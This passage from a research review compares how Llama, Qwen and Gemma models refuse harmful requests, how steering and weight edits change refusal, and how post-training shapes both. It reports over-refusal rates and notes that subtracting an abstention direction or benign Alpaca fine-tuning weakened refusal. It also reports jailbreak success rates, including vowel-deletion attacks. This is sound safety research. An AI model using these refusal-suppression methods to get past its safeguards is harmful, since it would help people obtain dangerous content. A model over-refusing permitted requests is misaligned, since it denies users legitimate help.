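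Mixture-of-experts models could also behave differently. They replace the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. An edit to one expert would affect only the tokens that reach it, and a steering vector added before the router could send tokens to different experts. Both effects are plausible, but the comparisons of norms and steering methods above did not test them because they used only dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLP in each layer.

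Models with similar architectures can produce refusals differently. In Chu and colleagues' patching test, for example, Llama 3 8B behaved unlike Llama 2 7B. The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B allow a closer comparison because they have the same architecture. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms on generated tokens varied seven times as much in the base version as in the chat version, a difference that architecture cannot explain. However, the two versions were generating different text. At the last token of the same prompts, their norms varied almost equally, by 8.8% and 8.0%, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the text the base model generates.

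## Post-training as a cause of family differences

A difference in how a Llama and a Qwen model respond to steering could come from architecture, pre-training or post-training, since the models differ in all three. Post-training is a likely cause because it trains the model to refuse, and so largely determines how much further an edit can increase refusal.

### How much room each model had left

ROSI raised harm refusal by 18.2 points in Yi 6B and by only 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama 3.1 8B already refused 98.2% of the requests, so it couldn't have gained more than 1.8. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining room that the edit closed:

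$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{100 - \text{before}}$$

For Yi 6B, this is 18.2 / 18.7, or 97%. The table applies the formula to Abu Shairah and colleagues' results, converted into counts out of 550 prompts.

| Model | Gain in harm refusal | Unsafe answers | Share of room closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 18.2 points | 103 → 3 | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.2 points | 113 → 40 | 65% |
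| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.8 points | 56 → 2 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.9 points | 53 → 4 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.2 points | 23 → 0 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5 points | 9 → 1 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.1 points | 6 → 0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 points | 10 → 5 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 points | 1 → 0 | 100% |

(Of the two refusal rates given for the unedited Qwen2.5 3B, the table uses 89.8%, which matches the printed gain of 9.8 points. With 99.5%, the edit would have removed one unsafe answer out of three.)

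Llama 3.2 1B has the second-largest gain but the second-smallest share. The 50% for Llama 3.1 8B comes from ten prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 81%, which is too wide to conclude that newer Llama models resist the edit. The four models that started above 98% had at most ten unsafe answers each, too few to rank families.

Jailbreaks leave more room for improvement, and they change which family responds better to ROSI. On WildJailbreak, the edit reduced successful attacks by 88% in Llama 3.1 8B but only 34% in Qwen2.5 3B. The edits may also have differed in strength.

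### How consistent are families?

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight chat models on four sets of prompts, collecting more than 7 million responses. They conclude that refusal behaviour is more stable within families than across them, and that post-training therefore shapes it more than architecture or size does. The table gives over-refusal rates for some of the Llama and Qwen models.

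| Model | OR-Bench | ToxiGen | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 17.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.9% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.3% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The Qwen models are fairly consistent, but the Llama models are not. Llama 3.3 70B behaves more like a Qwen model than like Llama 3 8B.

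The statistical support is also weak. In an analysis of variance, neither difference between families was significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and p = 0.14 for harmful answers). The over-refusal result can be reproduced from three Llama and three Qwen generations on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups. The paper cites Qwen's variance of 0.12 as evidence of stability but omits Llama's, which is about 31 by the same calculation.

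Even perfect stability would be only indirect evidence about post-training. Models in one family usually also share much of their architecture and pre-training data, which could also explain why they behave similarly. The audit also measured only unedited models, whose behaviour may not predict how they respond to an edit.

The audit includes two models built on the same base model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill 32B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B chat model, so they share an architecture and pre-training. DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to 15.7% of OR-Bench's 655 toxic prompts, while Alibaba's gave none. Post-training alone can therefore produce a large difference in safety.

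### One base model, several kinds of post-training

Post-training can also change how a model responds to steering. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) added a refusal direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to two post-trained versions. The version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model did with its own direction. The direction worked less well in the Instruct version, and the paper suggests that preference training had reduced an internal tendency to refuse.

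Other evidence points to the base model. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) studies abstention, where a model declines because a question has no clear answer. Subtracting an abstention direction also made Llama, Qwen and Gemma models answer harmful requests. When the researchers removed the part of this direction that overlapped with the refusal direction before subtracting it, the effect was much weaker in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama.

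They then repeated the test on Hermes 3 and Tulu 3, which other developers had trained from the same Llama base. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model did not refuse.

| Model | Full abstention direction | Overlap with refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 87% |
| Hermes 3 | 97% | 96% |
| Tulu 3 | 91% | 79% |

The Llama pattern appeared after three different kinds of post-training, so it probably comes at least partly from the base model. Post-training may still affect its size, since removing the overlap had a larger effect in Tulu 3.

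### Three base models, three training methods

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, varied both factors in one experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate good answers.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT) adds a written explanation of why the request is safe or harmful, which the model learns to produce before its answer.
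- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) uses pairs of answers and teaches the model to favour the better one.

For SFT and Ra-SFT, the team used the same 16,000 everyday prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs preference pairs, so they used 11,179 examples from BeaverTails instead. All runs made three passes through the data with an effective batch size of 128, which gives about 470 updates for SFT and 260 for ORPO. The training data is therefore the same only for SFT and Ra-SFT, although the paper describes it as fixed.

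In the table, lower is better in every column.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
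| | Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

In a rough comparison of row averages, the post-training method affected WildJailbreak success more than the model family did. Success averaged 42% after SFT, 40% after Ra-SFT and 15% after ORPO, while the averages for the three families ranged only from 29% for Gemma to 38% for Llama. Family mattered nearly as much as method for over-refusal, which averaged from 23% to 53% across methods and from 23% to 46% across families.

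ORPO's lead on jailbreaks may partly come from its data. Alpaca made up four fifths of the SFT data and none of ORPO's. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs on seven chat models, with a median rise of 22 points in compliance with harmful requests. The comparison is imperfect because those seven models had already learned to refuse. The fall in over-refusal from SFT to Ra-SFT, which happened in all three families, is the cleanest evidence that training method has an effect.

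The Qwen results are also uncertain because the starting model may already have had some safety training. Nguyen and colleagues say they started from base models, but they also call Qwen3 8B a reasoning model whose thinking mode they had to switch on or off, and Alibaba taught the model that mode in post-training. Before their training, Qwen's attack success rate on StrongREJECT was about half that of the other two models, which would be consistent with earlier safety training.

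Every method left Qwen vulnerable to attacks that disguise a request by deleting its vowels. These attacks still succeeded 18.3% of the time after ORPO, which blocked nearly all attacks in Llama and all of them in Gemma. This suggests that the starting model affects the outcome, although the test had only 60 prompts per type of attack.

### How training changes the refusal direction

Nguyen and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each trained model, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three families, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the Ra-SFT direction. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.80 to 0.72.

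The size of the direction relative to the activation norm also depended on the training method. After SFT or ORPO, it peaked in layers 22–27 of Llama and 22–30 of Qwen, then declined. After Ra-SFT, it rose gradually through the network. In Gemma, the ORPO direction kept growing into the late layers.

The team concludes that training on reasoning gives the model a distinct way of computing refusal. A simpler explanation is that a model that reasons before answering doesn't need to decide whether to refuse by the end of the prompt, so its activations at that point may contain less information about the decision.

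### Attention heads or MLPs?

To find out which components matter, the team replaced a component's output on a harmful prompt with its output on a harmless one. Let $L$ be the logit of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token. The effect of the replacement is

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

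Suppose $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. If patching a component lowers the harmful-prompt value from 4 to 1, then $\Delta = 0.5$ and the component supports refusal. If patching raises that value to 6, then $\Delta \approx -0.33$ and the component suppresses refusal.

| Model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
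| Gemma 2 9B | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP in layer 32 | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

MLPs dominate in Qwen after all three post-training methods. After each one, the top-ranked MLP stayed among the five strongest components in all 1,000 resamples of the prompts, and the strongest head after ORPO reached only +0.19. This fits the CBSE results, where scaling neurons produced most of the gain in Qwen2.5. In Llama, by contrast, the balance shifted from heads to MLPs depending on the training method, so the components that matter in one Llama model may differ from those in a Llama model with different post-training.

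There are two reasons for caution. The paper compares a whole MLP with a single attention head, which favours the MLP. It also says that Ra-SFT produces a similar kind of circuit in every architecture, but the strongest MLP supports refusal in Llama and opposes it in Gemma and Qwen. The main similarity is that an MLP ranks first in all three.

### Was the steering equally strong?

Nguyen and colleagues then steered the trained models towards refusal and tested them on 200 MMLU questions and 250 WildJailbreak prompts. For the Gemma and Qwen results in the table, they steered the five layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activation norm, with a slight adjustment for Gemma after Ra-SFT.

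| Model and measure | Strength 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT: MMLU | 35.5% | 16.5% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Qwen, SFT: MMLU | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.5% | 48.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, SFT: attack success | 32.8% | 24.8% | 15.6% | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemma, SFT: MMLU | 52.5% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 53.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT: attack success | 43.2% | 41.2% | 40.0% | 38.0% | 35.2% |
| Gemma, Ra-SFT: MMLU | 43.0% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 47.5% | 42.5% |
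| Gemma, Ra-SFT: attack success | 36.0% | 32.4% | 29.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |

Llama's score of zero is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving readable answers. The team concludes that safety and general ability overlap in Llama, partly overlap in Qwen, and are separate in Gemma.

That conclusion requires the steering to be equally strong in each model, and nothing in the paper indicates that it was. The team divides by the activation norm when it measures the size of the refusal direction, but when it steers, it adds the normalised direction multiplied by the same raw strengths in every model. The strength of the steering relative to the activations is therefore inversely proportional to the activation norm.

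Shi found a norm of about 14 in a Llama 3.1 8B chat model, so a vector of length 10 has a relative strength of about 0.7 in that model. Aparin and Gaintseva needed a wider range of raw strengths for Gemma 2 9B, which suggests that Gemma's norms are larger. The contrast between Llama and Gemma may therefore reflect the size of their norms.

Comparing models at an equal effect on safety avoids part of this problem. At strength 10, attack success fell by 52% in the SFT-trained Qwen, with no loss on MMLU. At strength 20, it fell by the same amount in the Ra-SFT-trained Gemma, with almost no loss. Compared this way, Qwen no longer looks like an intermediate case, though the match is only suggestive because the two models had different training. The team reports only MMLU for Llama, so the same comparison isn't possible for that model.

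The three Llama models are easier to compare with each other because they share an architecture. Steering at strength 5 lowered MMLU accuracy from 35.5% to 16.5% in the SFT model and from 28.5% to 11.5% in the ORPO model, but only from 31.5% to 24.5% in the Ra-SFT model. Post-training therefore seems to affect how much steering degrades a model, unless the difference arose because training also changed the norms.

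The team also found that steering works better at layers where the refusal direction is large than at layers where patching has the largest effect. Scale could affect this result too. In Gemma, the layers where patching has the largest effect are deeper in the network. Norms usually grow with depth, so the same raw strength would be a weaker intervention there.

Correcting for scale may not remove every difference. Wu and colleagues scaled the vectors to the norm and chose layers on separate data. In their experiments, steering towards concepts changed log-probability by 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B and by between 4.5 and 7.1 in four large Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. Post-training is again a possible cause, because the Gemma model had chat training and the two Qwen models did not.

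### Noise from seeds and temperature

Some apparent family differences may be noise. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four chat models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows how many prompts received more than one label.

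| Model | Temperature 0, five seeds | Temperature 1, five seeds | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Results varied even at temperature 0, probably because of small rounding differences on the GPUs. The judge also labeled identical responses inconsistently. For Qwen2.5, 81 prompts had mixed labels at temperature 0, and for at least 9 of them all five responses were identical.

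Many of these changes cancel out in an average, but they still matter when nearly all answers are already safe. Suppose that 5% of ROSI's 550 test prompts, about 28, are equally likely to get a safe or an unsafe answer. The number of unsafe answers would then typically differ by about four between two runs of the same model, which is close to the five that the edit to Llama 3.1 8B removed.

The training seed adds further variation. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, harmful compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26, across three training runs that differed only in seed. Nguyen and colleagues report one training seed per combination, so the differences of 1 to 6 points between their SFT and Ra-SFT models on WildJailbreak could plausibly reverse with another seed. ORPO's lead over SFT, at 17 to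 41 points, is less likely to be noise.

Their steering results also come from single runs. Steering at strength 0 should change nothing, yet the ORPO version of Qwen scored 49.5% on MMLU with the steering code attached to one set of layers and 57.0% with it attached to another. The team warns that attaching the code can shift the baseline. When they ran the same Gemma model twice, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

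### A design that could separate the causes

A better experiment would give several base models the same set of post-training recipes and repeat each combination with several seeds. If $y_{bts}$ is the effect of a weight edit on base model $b$ with training recipe $t$ and seed $s$, then

$$y_{bts} = \mu + B_b + T_t + I_{bt} + \varepsilon_{bts}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $B_b$ the effect of the base model, $T_t$ the effect of the recipe, and $\varepsilon_{bts}$ the noise. The interaction $I_{bt}$ measures how a recipe's effect varies between base models, as ORPO's may in Gemma. With only one seed per combination, researchers cannot tell the interaction from noise. Three base models, three recipes and three seeds would take 27 training runs.

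Every recipe should use the same prompts in the same order. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that teaching models to refuse harmful requests first and unanswerable questions second substantially reduced their general ability, while the reverse order preserved it.

The researchers would then edit all 27 models at several matched relative strengths, using separate prompts to choose the layers and random directions as a control. They would sample several responses per prompt and compare over-refusal and coherence at the same rate of refusing harmful requests. The harmful test prompts should be hard enough that no model refuses nearly all of them before editing.

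Even this design would not isolate the effect of architecture, because $B_b$ also includes pre-training. To isolate it, researchers would have to pre-train small models on the same text with one architectural difference, such as Gemma's extra normalisation, and then apply the same post-training recipes to each.

As a first step that requires no training, researchers could apply ROSI at the same relative strength to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Hermes 3 and Tulu 3, which share a base model. Any difference in response larger than the noise would have to come from post-training.
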